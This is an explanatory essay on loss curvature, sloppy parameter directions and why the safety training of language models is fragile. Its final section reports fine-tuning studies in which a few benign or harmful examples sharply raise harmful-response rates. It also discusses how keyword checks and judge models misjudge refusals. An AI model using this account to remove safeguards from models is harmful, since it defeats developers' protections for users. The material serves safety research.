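# Sloppy parameter directions and the fragility of safety training to small weight changes

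## What do loss, curvature and safety training mean for a model's weights?

A large language model is a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Physicists who study models with many parameters have found that most small changes to their parameters barely affect the models' predictions, while a few affect them a lot. They call a direction of change sloppy if it has little effect and stiff if it has a large one.

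Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but small further changes to the weights can undo this safety training while leaving general ability mostly intact. Together, these observations suggest that refusals may depend on directions in weight space that seem negligible when ranked by their effect on average prediction error. Testing this hypothesis requires some geometry, some statistics and an understanding of how researchers count refusals.

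### Weights, loss and training

A dot on a sheet of paper can represent a model with two weights, with the first weight giving the dot's horizontal position and the second its vertical position. The smallest of the Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, has seven billion weights, so it is a single point in a space with seven billion axes, called its weight space. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change to all the weights at once, such as raising one slightly, lowering another by twice as much, and leaving a third alone.

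Every point has a loss, a number for how badly the model at that point predicts. The usual choice for language models, which Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, sets out for neural networks in general, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₙ for a piece of text and yₙ for what followed it. If a model gives the right next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. Ordinary loss is the average of these losses over typical text, in which harmful requests are rare or absent.

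Training moves the point in small steps. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shifts the weights slightly the opposite way. Pretraining does this on a vast body of text and ends at a point where the model has a broad command of language and facts but no particular tendency to refuse anything. Safety training then moves the point again, as developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that the chat version of Llama 2 went through both. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models at 20 steps along the straight line in weight space from the pretrained Llama 2 7B to its chat version. The chat version answered far fewer harmful requests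 than the pretrained one.

Fine-tuning moves the weights further, and often someone other than the developer does it. Qi and colleagues describe it as finding the change Δθ to the safety-trained weights θ that makes a new set of example answers as probable as possible. This objective includes only the new examples, so if they contain no refusals, nothing in it preserves the model's earlier refusals. Benign fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, such as school mathematics problems.

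Many users train a low-rank update (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) instead of letting every weight vary freely. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA keeps this matrix fixed and adds the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the thin matrix has eight columns, the change has at most eight independent directions, and training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the directions of the change to each matrix but not its size, so a low-rank update can still move the weights far from their original values.

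### The Hessian and its principal directions

Suppose training has brought the weights to a minimum, a point from which no small move lowers the loss. What does a small change d cost? Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + d) = L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd + smaller terms

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j records how the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so g drops out:

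L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ ½ dᵀHd

The Hessian thus holds the curvature of the loss in every direction, meaning how fast the loss rises, to second order, as the weights move that way. Because H is symmetric, there is always a set of mutually perpendicular principal directions, its eigenvectors, each with a curvature of its own, its eigenvalue λ. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the lengths of d along them, the cost is a plain sum:

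½ dᵀHd = ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

The full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

In a model with two weights and curvatures of 100 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 along the first principal direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step along the second raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, ten thousand times less. Because the loss is logarithmic, a rise of 0.5 cuts the probability the model typically gives the right token to about 61% of its previous value, while a rise of 0.00005 cuts it by about one part in twenty thousand. A step along the second direction would have to be 10 units long to raise the loss by 0.5.

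The direction with curvature 100 is stiff and the one with curvature 0.01 is sloppy. These terms are relative, so a direction is sloppy only in comparison with the stiffest directions for the same loss. If the curvature is exactly zero, the direction is degenerate, and the loss changes along it only at higher order or not at all. This happens when a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, so that raising one and lowering the other by the same amount makes no difference. Sloppy directions therefore cannot be found by looking for unimportant weights, since changing either of these two weights alone does change the output.

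Trained networks tend to have Hessian spectra with a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers, as Arjevani (2026) describes in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports a largest eigenvalue of about 217, with most of the others near zero, for a small GPT-style model that learned a letter-shifting task on Shakespeare's text.

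A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is too many to write down. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) instead multiply the Hessian H by one direction v at a time. They compute the gradient a short way forward and a short way back along v, then divide the difference by the distance between the two points. This gives Hv. They used many such products to estimate the spectrum for models of around 100 billion parameters.

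Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in the spectra, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions. Real models therefore do not sit exactly at a minimum, and ½ dᵀHd estimates the change in loss less accurately for them than for the toy model. Granziol and Juarev also tested a popular shortcut that ignores interactions between blocks of weights. Its errors could be as large as the quantity it approximates.

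### The Fisher information matrix

The Hessian concerns error against a set of correct answers. One can also ask how much a weight change alters the model's outputs, right or wrong. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities, which is zero when they agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart:

D(d) = Σ p(y | θ) log [ p(y | θ) / p(y | θ + d) ]

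At d = 0 the divergence is zero. Its slope there is −Σ p ∇log p = −Σ ∇p = −∇(Σ p), and this is zero as well, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The first term to survive is therefore the quadratic one. Its matrix, −Σ p ∇²log p, is the Fisher information matrix F, and so

D(d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives the full derivation. For a language model, we average F over a chosen set of inputs, so the matrix depends on that choice. An equivalent way to compute F is to sample answers from the model itself, take the gradient of each answer's log-probability, multiply each gradient by its transpose and average the results.

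The argument doesn't assume that the model is at a minimum, which gives F an advantage over H for models whose training stopped partway. F also can't have negative eigenvalues. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) defines stiff and sloppy directions through the eigenvalues of F.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the Fisher matrix F matches the Hessian of the loss H exactly when the model fits its data perfectly, and that the possible gap between them grows with the prediction errors. No model predicts text perfectly, so ranking directions by F may give a different order than ranking them by H.

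They mainly criticize a third matrix, confusingly named the "empirical Fisher". It uses the answers recorded in the data, whereas the true Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model, and it isn't guaranteed to capture curvature. This matters for safety because *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the empirical version, with refusals as the recorded answers, and computes it block by block.

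### Scoring refusals and general ability

Loss varies smoothly with the weights, but researchers mostly score a response as either a refusal or not. The standard measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers often call it the attack success rate, even when they made the requests directly, without an attack. Measuring it requires a list of requests, such as the 520 in the benchmark AdvBench, and a rule for telling an answer from a refusal.

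The cheapest rule is a keyword check, which labels hundreds of thousands of responses for free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as harmful if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and is not an error or block message from the provider. Checks like this miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. Qi and colleagues found working instructions for a cyberattack that counted as a refusal because they ended by noting that such attacks are illegal. They also found an article that counted as harmful although the model, asked to link vaccines to autism, had written that no link exists. Peng and colleagues found that a pretrained model scored as partly safe because it repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and the check mistook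 that wording for refusals.

The alternative is a judging model, a second language model that reads the request and grades the response. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful. The choice of rule changes the results a good deal. On the same outputs from one fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmful-response rate was 44.55% by the keyword check and 31.8% by GPT-4. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, report the average score on the five-point scale rather than a rate. Results from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers score responses and summarize the scores in the same way.

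Studies differ on how far the judges can be trusted. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on 400 responses, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 for a harmful-or-not verdict. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o and a human disagreed on only 2 of 250 refusal labels, though the prompts were benign or borderline. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several widely used judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance on the outputs of adversarial attacks and of repeated direct requests.

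In that audit, people labeled only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most outputs and which any judge gets right, so the figure understates how well judges do on a full set of responses. It still shows that they are poor at telling real compliance from false alarms. Such errors are unlikely to explain a jump in the harmful-response rate from near zero to most requests when the same judge scores both models, unless the weight change also garbled the model's text. But a gap of a few points between two methods deserves little weight.

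Garbled text is one reason researchers test general ability alongside safety. The toolkit *SafeTuneBed* (2025) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; MT-Bench, in which a judging model grades open-ended answers; and held-out questions from the fine-tuning task. Guo and colleagues use accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.00 out of 10 and Llama 2 7B chat scores 6.27. Qi and colleagues call a fall from 8.00 to 7.46 slight.

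None of these tests measures loss on ordinary text. A model can become less confident in the right answer but still choose it, which raises its loss without changing its test score. A report that a model kept its abilities after a weight change is therefore only indirect evidence that the change was sloppy for ordinary text.

### Which loss?

Any summary of curvature ranks directions by their effect on some loss, or on the outputs for some set of inputs, and the ranking can change with the choice. Springer and colleagues therefore compute a separate Fisher matrix F for each of a model's skills, using that skill's own data, and estimate the damage that a change Δθ does to the skill as ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. Safety curvature is the same kind of measure computed on harmful requests, with refusals as the reference answers. In the two-weight model, the direction with curvature 0.01 on ordinary text might have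 curvature 100 on harmful requests. This is mathematically possible, but there is no mathematical reason to expect it. If large models are like that, a ranking by ordinary loss puts a direction on which refusals depend in last place. Whether they are is an empirical question, and showing that average loss fails to register lost refusals would not settle it. That may happen even if safety is not limited to a few sensitive directions, and if it is, those directions need not be sloppy for ordinary text.

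## What is a sloppy model, and are large neural networks sloppy?

The idea of a sloppy model comes from cell biology. To simulate how a cell reacts to a hormone, a biologist writes a differential equation for each kind of molecule involved, and every reaction has a rate constant that is hard to measure inside a living cell. Kevin Brown and his co-workers built such a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells and fitted its 48 parameters together to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Even after fitting, the 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

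### Loose parameters, tight predictions

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested whether this was a peculiarity of one model. They collected 17 models of cell division, circadian clocks, metabolism and signalling, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. For every model they measured how far the predictions drift when the parameters θ move away from their published values θ*:

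χ²(θ) = average of [ (y(θ, t) − y(θ*, t)) / σ ]²

Here y is the amount of one kind of molecule at time t, σ is the largest amount it reaches, and the average runs over molecules, experimental conditions and times. They computed the Hessian of χ² at θ* with respect to the logarithms of the parameters. A step is therefore a percentage change, and the units of the rate constants don't affect the result. Because the "data" come from the model itself, the fit is perfect and the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix.

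In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't. The parameter values that fit the data about equally well form an ellipsoid, whose width along each principal direction is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. An eigenvalue ratio of a million therefore makes the ellipsoid a thousand times as wide in its longest direction as in its shortest. The ellipsoid is also tilted relative to the parameter axes, because its principal directions tend to mix many parameters.

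In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Transtrum, Machta and colleagues explain the pattern with a simpler case, a sum of exponential decays. Suppose a sample holds one unit each of two radioactive substances, with decay rates of 1.0 and 1.2, and an instrument records only the total. After one unit of time, 0.669 units remain. If both rates were 1.1 instead, 0.666 would remain, a difference that many instruments would miss. If each original rate were 0.1 higher, 0.605 would remain. The total is therefore much more sensitive to the average rate than to the difference between the rates, because an increase in one rate can offset a decrease in the other. An instrument that counted each substance separately would reveal both rates.

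This also explains Brown's result. Fitting a model to its collective behaviour fixes the stiff combinations of parameters, because that behaviour depends on them, but leaves the rest poorly constrained. More data of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that even with ideal data, with 100 times as many data points as parameters and a 10% error on each point, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

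By contrast, the errors from measuring each parameter directly are unrelated to the slant of the ellipsoid, so some of the error falls along the stiff directions. In the growth-factor model, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that such measurements had to be very precise and complete to give useful predictions.

Not every model is sloppy. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) shows that fitting a flat plane to scattered points gives eigenvalues of roughly equal size. There is no agreed threshold for sloppiness, but *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) suggests calling a model sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest.

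### Diffusing particles and magnets

Physicists had long known that some theories work without microscopic detail. Machta and colleagues asked whether sloppiness is the same phenomenon, using two models for which physics already explains why that detail is unnecessary.

In their first model, particles hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the rates at which a particle stays put or hops one, two or three sites to the left or right. All particles start at the same site, and the observer counts the particles at each site some time later.

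After one step, the density at each site equals a different one of the seven parameters, so all seven eigenvalues are equal and the model is not sloppy. After several steps, the observer sees only sums of hops, and the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination is the total of the seven parameters. If it is slightly above one, the number of particles grows with every step, so a total of 1.01 multiplies their number by 2.7 in 100 steps. The second stiffest is the average hop, or drift, which shifts the whole cloud of particles further with each step. The third is the spread of the hops, which sets the diffusion constant.

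The remaining combinations describe finer features of the hops, such as lopsidedness, and they fade fastest. A sum of many independent hops approaches a bell curve almost whatever the individual hops look like. This is why the diffusion equation needs only three terms:

∂ρ/∂t = D∇²ρ − v·∇ρ + Rρ

where ρ is the density of particles, D the diffusion constant, v the drift and R the rate at which particles appear.

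The second model, the Ising model of a magnet, is a square grid of spins that each point up or down. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters: an external magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. They simulated a 64 by 64 grid at its critical temperature, where aligned spins form patches of every size. When every spin was visible, two eigenvalues were large and the other 11 clustered.

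Next, they hid half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remaining spins, and so on. Hiding spins only removes information, so no eigenvalue can grow. The two largest eigenvalues barely shrank. They correspond to the external field and the distance from the critical temperature, which both affect the pattern over long distances and so can be estimated even from a sparse sample of spins. Each of the other eigenvalues shrank by its own constant factor per round, which produced a typical sloppy spectrum.

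In both models, then, sloppiness comes from observing a system at a scale much coarser than its mechanism. The argument is weaker for cell biology. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many models outside physics have no clear separation between a fine scale and a coarse one, and that nobody can simplify them by the same systematic procedure. They show that the eigenvalue spectra of those models resemble the spectra of the physics models, but the cause of the sloppiness may differ.

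### When a simpler model will do

If observations depend on only a few combinations of parameters, a model that keeps those few and drops the rest should predict the observations about as well as the full model. For example, predicting how ink spreads in water requires the diffusion constant but not the shape of the water molecule. For the same reason, a model can predict well even when its individual parameters are very uncertain.

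Transtrum and colleagues state that the inference holds only if the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. For example, an Ising model with couplings only between nearest neighbours describes the large-scale pattern of a real magnet near its critical point very well, but Machta and colleagues note that it describes the same magnet poorly for someone who observes every spin. The couplings it leaves out are sloppy for the coarse observations but matter for the fine ones. Sloppiness therefore depends on the chosen experiments as well as on the model. Likewise, if most weight directions of a language model are sloppy for ordinary text, a simpler model is justified for predicting ordinary text, but not for predicting refusals.

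Eigenvalues are also an imperfect guide to how simple a model is, because they change with the units of the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues therefore look at predictions directly. Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 50 measurements. Each setting of its parameters gives 50 numbers, which are a point in a 50-dimensional space, and all possible settings together trace out a surface. In sloppy models this surface is long in one direction and narrower in each successive direction, with the widths falling geometrically. Transtrum and colleagues call this shape a hyper-ribbon, because an ordinary ribbon is also long, less wide and very thin.

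For models that predict a smooth curve over time, the shape follows from the mathematics of interpolation. Once the curve's values at a few times are known, the values in between can vary only a little, and each additional known value reduces that variation. The model then behaves like a rule for interpolating between observations, however many parameters it has.

### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

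Researchers separately discovered that neural networks' Hessian spectra have a near-zero bulk and a few outliers. Arjevani traces the observation to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1998. In 2016 and 2018, Sagun and colleagues trained networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, using handwritten digits and artificial clusters of points. They found the same pattern, and the number of outliers roughly matched the number of classes. Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, later found similar spectra in many architectures and datasets. Researchers also found that the gradients are concentrated along the outlier directions, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) recounts. At any moment, training therefore pushes the weights mainly along stiff directions.

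For a classifier with ten classes, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight directions whose curvatures were clear outliers, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6. The median curvature in the bulk was 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest outlier. A step along a typical direction would have to be about 250 times as long as one along the stiffest direction to raise the loss by the same amount.

Such a network is clearly sloppy by the relative standard, which requires a large ratio between the curvatures of stiff and sloppy directions. But its spectrum has a gap between eight outliers and everything else, whereas the eigenvalues that Gutenkunst and colleagues found in biology fell steadily with no gap. Other networks fall in between. Machta and colleagues include a small neural network among their examples of geometric decay, and Granziol and Juarev cite work that found power-law decay, which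 is eventually slower than geometric decay, in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. All of these spectra have many directions of very low curvature, but they differ in how many directions have intermediate curvature. Refusals could well depend on a direction of intermediate curvature.

### Why the data matter

Deep networks can fit even random labels, so the usual explanation of a hyper-ribbon, that the model is too inflexible to produce most conceivable predictions, can't be right for them. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the data instead.

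In one experiment, researchers trained many networks, with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, to classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Many times during training, they recorded the probabilities that each network gave to each class. Each record is a point in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but two dimensions captured 71% of the distances between the points, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. Networks with different architectures followed much the same low-dimensional paths, and linear models, which only multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, followed similar ones.

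Linear models are simple enough to solve exactly. Let r be the list of a model's errors on its n training examples. If training minimizes the average squared error by gradient descent with step size α, the errors after one more step are

r(t+1) = (I − αK) r(t)

where I is the identity matrix and K is the input correlation matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the product xᵢ·xⱼ/n of two training inputs. Along a principal direction of K with eigenvalue λ, the error therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at each step. With α = 0.5, a pattern with λ = 1 loses half its error at every step. A pattern with λ = 0.001 still has 95% of its error after 100 steps.

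For a linear model, K also has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian of the loss. If the eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix fall geometrically, so does the curvature in weight space. Mao and colleagues call data with this pattern sloppy and find that real data usually are. They computed the correlations for photographs, for Wikipedia passages that a language model had turned into lists of numbers, and for recordings of birds. In each case the eigenvalues spanned a very large range and were spaced nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

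Whether the paths of differently initialized linear models form a thin hyper-ribbon also depends on how large the initial weights are compared with the weights that would solve the task. If the initial weights are small, all models start from nearly the same predictions and move towards the same target, so a few dimensions capture most of the variation between their paths. In the paper's calculations, three dimensions captured 95% of the variation across a wide range of conditions once the solution's weights were about nine times as large as the initial ones. Large initial weights spread out the starting points, so more dimensions are needed.

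The last factor is the length of training. The scattered starting points mostly affect the ribbon's small eigenvalues, and longer training increases these, which makes the ribbon thicker.

The argument extends from linear models to deep networks because the two resemble each other. The resemblance is fairly good, since the map that Mao and colleagues built from the paths of linear models alone also preserved the distances between deep networks well. But the map shows predictions on a set of images, and Mao and colleagues say that the networks differ vastly in weight space. Their theory gives a reason to expect many sloppy directions in a network trained on natural data, but it does not identify those directions or establish what else they affect.

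Mao and colleagues also conclude that further training on new data changes a sloppy model's predictions only slightly. Fine-tuning that removes refusals seems to contradict this, unless refusing harmful requests counts as a different task from the one that made the model sloppy. Their account allows that reading, since they describe sloppiness as partly a property of the questions one asks of a model.

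Experiments on language models also suggest that the data matter. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, computed Hessian spectra of trained language models on different kinds of input. On random data, the spectrum had a large peak near zero and no outliers. Outliers appeared on news articles, and a larger sample produced more of them. Whether a direction in a language model is stiff therefore depends on the kind of text used to compute the Hessian.

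Data can't be the full explanation, however. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyses networks made of several linear layers in a row, and finds separate clusters of eigenvalues that come from the stacking. Suppose the network has L layers and each weight matrix has r nonzero singular values (roughly, the number of independent patterns that it passes on), all of about the same size. Then r² eigenvalues are each a sum of L similar terms. Each eigenvalue in a second cluster has only one such term, so it is about L times smaller. All the other eigenvalues are exactly zero. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r = 10, there are 100 large eigenvalues and 1,800 smaller nonzero ones. In a network of 50 layers, the large eigenvalues are about 50 times the size of the smaller ones, a much lower ratio than in sloppy models from biology.

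### The largest spectra so far

Granziol estimated the spectra of large models with the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting direction by the Hessian. After ten multiplications, it gives ten representative curvatures, each with a weight that estimates the share of all directions it represents. The ten values reproduce some statistics of the spectrum, such as its average and variance. They locate the largest and smallest curvatures fairly well but give little information about how the rest are distributed.

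For a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, tested on Wikipedia text, one of the ten values, 0.0145, carried nearly all the weight. The other nine ranged from −82,222 to 21,408 and together carried less than a billionth of it. On news articles, the dominant value was 0.000001, and the others again carried less than a billionth of the weight. Granziol attributes the difference between the two dominant values to the random starting direction, which shows how rough the estimates are.

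In 2026, Granziol and Juarev extended the measurement to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They published the result as a plot and describe it as only indicative. They used a single dataset, WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles and contains no conversations. The model read 64 tokens at a time, about two sentences, so the measurement missed anything that depends on a longer context. They ran ten Lanczos iterations and, to save memory, left out a correction that keeps successive directions perpendicular. Without it, the method can report the same eigenvalue more than once, though they saw no obvious sign of this after so few iterations.

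The calculation also requires choosing how far to move the weights when comparing gradients. In tests on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, the outliers appeared only for distances between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The calculation for the 120-billion-parameter model used 0.0001, the lower end of the range where outliers appeared in the small model. Reassuringly, the small model's spectrum hardly changed with 30 times as much text, and the spectrum of a model nine times its size was less sensitive to the distance.

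The large negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest curvature was downward. This may be partly because the test text differs from the training data. For Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he measured the loss on a larger sample of those data. They remained on Wikipedia text, even with a larger sample. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so this check isn't available for most large models. Sloppy-model theory also uses the Fisher information matrix, so a Hessian spectrum like this one is at best an approximate test of it.

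The measurements clearly suggest that large language models are sloppy in the sense that almost all directions have very little curvature compared with the stiffest ones, at least for short passages of ordinary text. We don't know whether their eigenvalues also fall geometrically, as in the models from biology, because ten numbers are too few to show this for 120 billion directions.

### Broken symmetry

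In October 2026, Arjevani proposed a different origin for the bulk and the outliers. Arjevani compares a trained network with a nearby, more symmetric version of the same problem, in which symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal or zero. The real problem breaks this symmetry slightly, so the equal eigenvalues separate.

The smallest example is a three-layer network that separates two clouds of points, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates of every point leaves the clouds unchanged. Any small change to the network's first layer has a counterpart in which the changes to the two coordinates' weights are swapped. The original change affects a point exactly as its counterpart affects the point with swapped coordinates. These two points are equally common, so both changes have the same effect on the average loss, although the weights themselves need not be symmetric.

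Without the bias terms of its last layer (constants that the layer adds to its outputs), the network has 16 weights. Its symmetry under the exchange of coordinates and a few similar operations makes every nonzero eigenvalue occur twice. There are three such pairs, and the other ten eigenvalues are exactly zero. Restoring the two bias terms breaks the symmetry and splits two of the pairs into four separate values. The larger of these two pairs becomes two isolated outliers. The number of zero eigenvalues rises to 12 out of 18.

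The same reasoning explains the link between outliers and classes. If the centres of k clouds lie at right angles to one another, symmetry gives k − 1 directions the same large curvature. Moving the centres to random positions splits this shared value into k − 1 separate outliers.

Arjevani's account covers cases that earlier explanations miss. The bulk remains even when there are far more training examples than weights. One earlier explanation attributed it to a shortage of data, since a network with more weights than examples must have some directions that no example constrains. A network that predicts a single number can also have as many outliers as it has inputs, which doesn't fit another explanation that tied the outliers to the number of outputs.

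The detailed proofs concern three-layer networks and artificial data. Arjevani also reports approximate symmetries in the hidden layers of trained image classifiers, but only briefly sketches a minimal example for transformers, the architecture of language models. Text has no obvious counterpart to exchanging two coordinates. Mao and colleagues would also expect sloppy data to produce a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero, so finding one in a language model does not favour either explanation.

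### Small curvature and zero curvature

A spectrum computed with limited precision can't easily distinguish a very small eigenvalue from zero. The dominant value of 0.000001 in DeepSeek's model is only about ten times the arithmetic's rounding error, and Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian has truly flat directions or a great many nearly flat ones. The difference hardly matters for compressing a model, but it matters a good deal in theory. If a direction has small curvature, enough data will eventually fix the weights along it, and a long enough step will raise the loss noticeably. Neither is guaranteed for a degenerate direction, which has exactly zero curvature.

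Some degenerate directions follow from the architecture. A language model turns a list of scores, one for each possible next token, into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the last hidden layer has 4,096 units and connects fully to the scores, this alone gives at least 4,096 degenerate directions, as Arjevani proves for networks in general. Moving along these directions can't affect refusals, because it changes no output on any input. Other directions are flat only on typical text, so moving along them might still affect refusals. A spectrum computed on typical text doesn't distinguish the two kinds. One advantage of studying zero curvature rather than small curvature is that it stays zero however one measures distance in weight space.

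Mao and colleagues credit the statistician Sumio Watanabe, among others, with showing that layered networks have many zero eigenvalues. Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models of this kind, for which the usual quadratic approximation fails. Instead of curvature, it measures volume. Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value, and ask how fast their volume V shrinks as ε becomes smaller. Leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

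V(ε) ∝ εᵃ

and the exponent a is the learning coefficient. A model with p weights and no degenerate directions has a = p/2. Degeneracy makes a smaller.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how the learning coefficient a differs from the Hessian. If the loss is x² + y², the settings whose loss is at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so a = 1. If the loss is x² + y⁴, the region's width is proportional to ε^½ in one direction and ε^¼ in the other, so a = ¾. If the loss is x² alone, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to ε^½, so a = ½. The last two losses have the same Hessian at the minimum, with a curvature of 2 along x and 0 along y, but different learning coefficients. A sloppy direction does not lower a if its curvature is small but not zero, so the loss x² + 0.000001y² still has a = 1.

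Researchers estimate a real network's local learning coefficient by moving the weights at random near their trained values and averaging the rise in loss. Because the weights move a finite distance, the estimate may not distinguish a very sloppy direction from a degenerate one.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, found no relationship between how many weights a small network could lose while staying accurate and its local learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy. Their networks added numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. The researchers set growing fractions of the smallest weights to zero and measured accuracy. In one setting they could delete 95% of the weights for a 5% drop in accuracy. One likely reason for the lack of a relationship is that pruning removes individual weights, whereas a degenerate direction usually combines many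 of them.

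## How small a weight change can undo safety training?

Changing the weights of a safety-trained language model can damage its general ability, its tendency to refuse harmful requests, or both. Researchers have tried three kinds of change that are small in some sense: training the model further on a little data, removing a few chosen weights, and compressing the model so that it needs less memory and computation.

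### Further training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmful-response rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2 7B chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps. Training it on 50 examples instead raised the rate to 80.3%, and using 100 examples did not raise it further.

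Training on just ten harmless examples that taught the models to put obedience first raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. Data that wasn't designed to weaken safety also raised the rate. One pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, a similar collection, weakened safety slightly less in both models.

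Training longer on Alpaca did not further weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. Its harmfulness rate was 27.3% after three passes through the data and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted and become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Larger steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama 2's safety.

Those models are now old, but newer open models show the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of them with low-rank updates for one pass, using up to five kinds of benign data. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in each model's refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it refuses), averaged over seven benchmarks.

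| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but by very different amounts. Training on code barely changed Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on harmful requests but cut Llama 3.2 3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise, though the larger ones probably aren't.

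*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a less reassuring result than the mathematics column shows. In its experiment, low-rank fine-tuning on GSM8K, the same set of school mathematics problems, substantially damaged the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Seth and colleagues used the same model, dataset and general method, so the outcome must also depend on the details of the training or of the safety test.

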